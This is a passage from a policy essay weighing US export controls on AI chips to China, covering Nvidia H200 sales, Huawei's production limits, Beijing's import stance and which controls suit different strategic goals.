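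This position has some historical support. French spinners expanded when the Napoleonic blockade kept out British competitors, and Chinese suppliers filed more patents after the 2007 controls on their American rivals' goods. According to Jensen Huang, Nvidia once had more than 90% of China's AI chip market and has since lost most of it (NDTV's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Believes China Could Eventually Welcome AI Chips*). According to Chinese media reports cited by the House committee, domestic firms supplied 25% of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

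The controls are not the only cause of growth in China's chip supply. China set out its plans for technological self-reliance in 2015, seven years before the main chip controls, and officials have pressed chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment. Huawei also has more customers than it can supply, so its immediate limits are memory and manufacturing capacity. Controls probably increase China's effort to replace foreign chips while denying it some of the tools for doing so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists faster growth in China's chip supply as a possible side effect of tighter controls and calls its extent "unclear", which still seems right.

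The sales carry a more certain cost, because they provide compute. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would come to:

600,000 × 15,800 ≈ 9.5 billion TPP

That is about two-thirds of the roughly 14 billion implied by Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". The House committee cites this as evidence that H200s would help Chinese developers until domestic chips are good enough.

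Whether the strategy works also depends on Beijing. Four days after President Trump announced the H200 policy, Sacks said that China was rejecting the chips in favour of its own (Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). Chinese companies still wanted them: by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. The obstacle was the Chinese government, which could protect Huawei's market even if Washington allowed the exports.

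Beijing could even turn partial sales to its advantage. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* says officials considered making companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing H200s. *The Information* later described a plan that would have admitted fewer than 200,000 H200s for training while favouring Chinese processors for inference. China would get Nvidia chips for the work Huawei does worst, and Huawei would keep most of its customers, whereas Sacks's strategy needs Huawei to lose them.

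The SCALE Act, a bill the committee supports, would tie the limit on American sales to what China can already make in quantity. American companies could then compete for Huawei's customers without supplying a level of chip that China lacks. This is a better answer than a fixed allowance to the objection about bridging the gap, but officials would need a reliable estimate of Chinese production, and current estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

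### Priorities that depend on the goal

In its memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted that Washington approved H200 sales in the same month that Congress moved to restrict cloud access. It said this sent mixed signals about what the United States was trying to achieve. The routes a combined control regime would have to close depend heavily on that goal.

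A few measures make sense under all three positions. Protecting unreleased weights prevents the largest single transfer, and the developers who own them would bear most of the cost. Stopping the smuggling of the newest chips is consistent with all three, since Sacks wanted to sell older chips but withhold the best ones. All three also depend on better information about where chips are and who uses them. Limits on the most advanced chipmaking equipment fit as well, because selling chips can weaken Huawei only while Huawei can't easily make its own.

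To delay a rival's next frontier model, a control regime would mainly have to close the routes to large clusters: large-scale rental, bulk smuggling, and the supply of memory and equipment for domestic training chips. A government can ignore a few hundred chips in a rented data centre, since they would take decades to train a model like Grok 4. Distillation deserves attention because it is quick and affects post-training, but blocking it won't make up for leaving the supply of chips open.

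Limiting wide deployment is a much larger task. Inference doesn't require one big cluster, so it can run on older H200s, graphics cards and slow domestic chips. At DeepSeek's published speed, even 750 H800s could serve 14 million chat users. Protecting a secret model helps little if an open-weight one is good enough for office work. A government trying to prevent this kind of use would have to restrict ordinary commercial hardware, at a high cost to companies that do no frontier research.

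National limits on chips come too late to prevent a single dangerous use, such as an attack on a particular computer network, because a few servers may be enough for it. The useful controls are securing the model weights, checking who can use the strongest models, and restricting what those models will do. Once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, these controls no longer keep the capability from attackers. Defenders then have to find and fix the flaws in their own networks before an attacker finds them.
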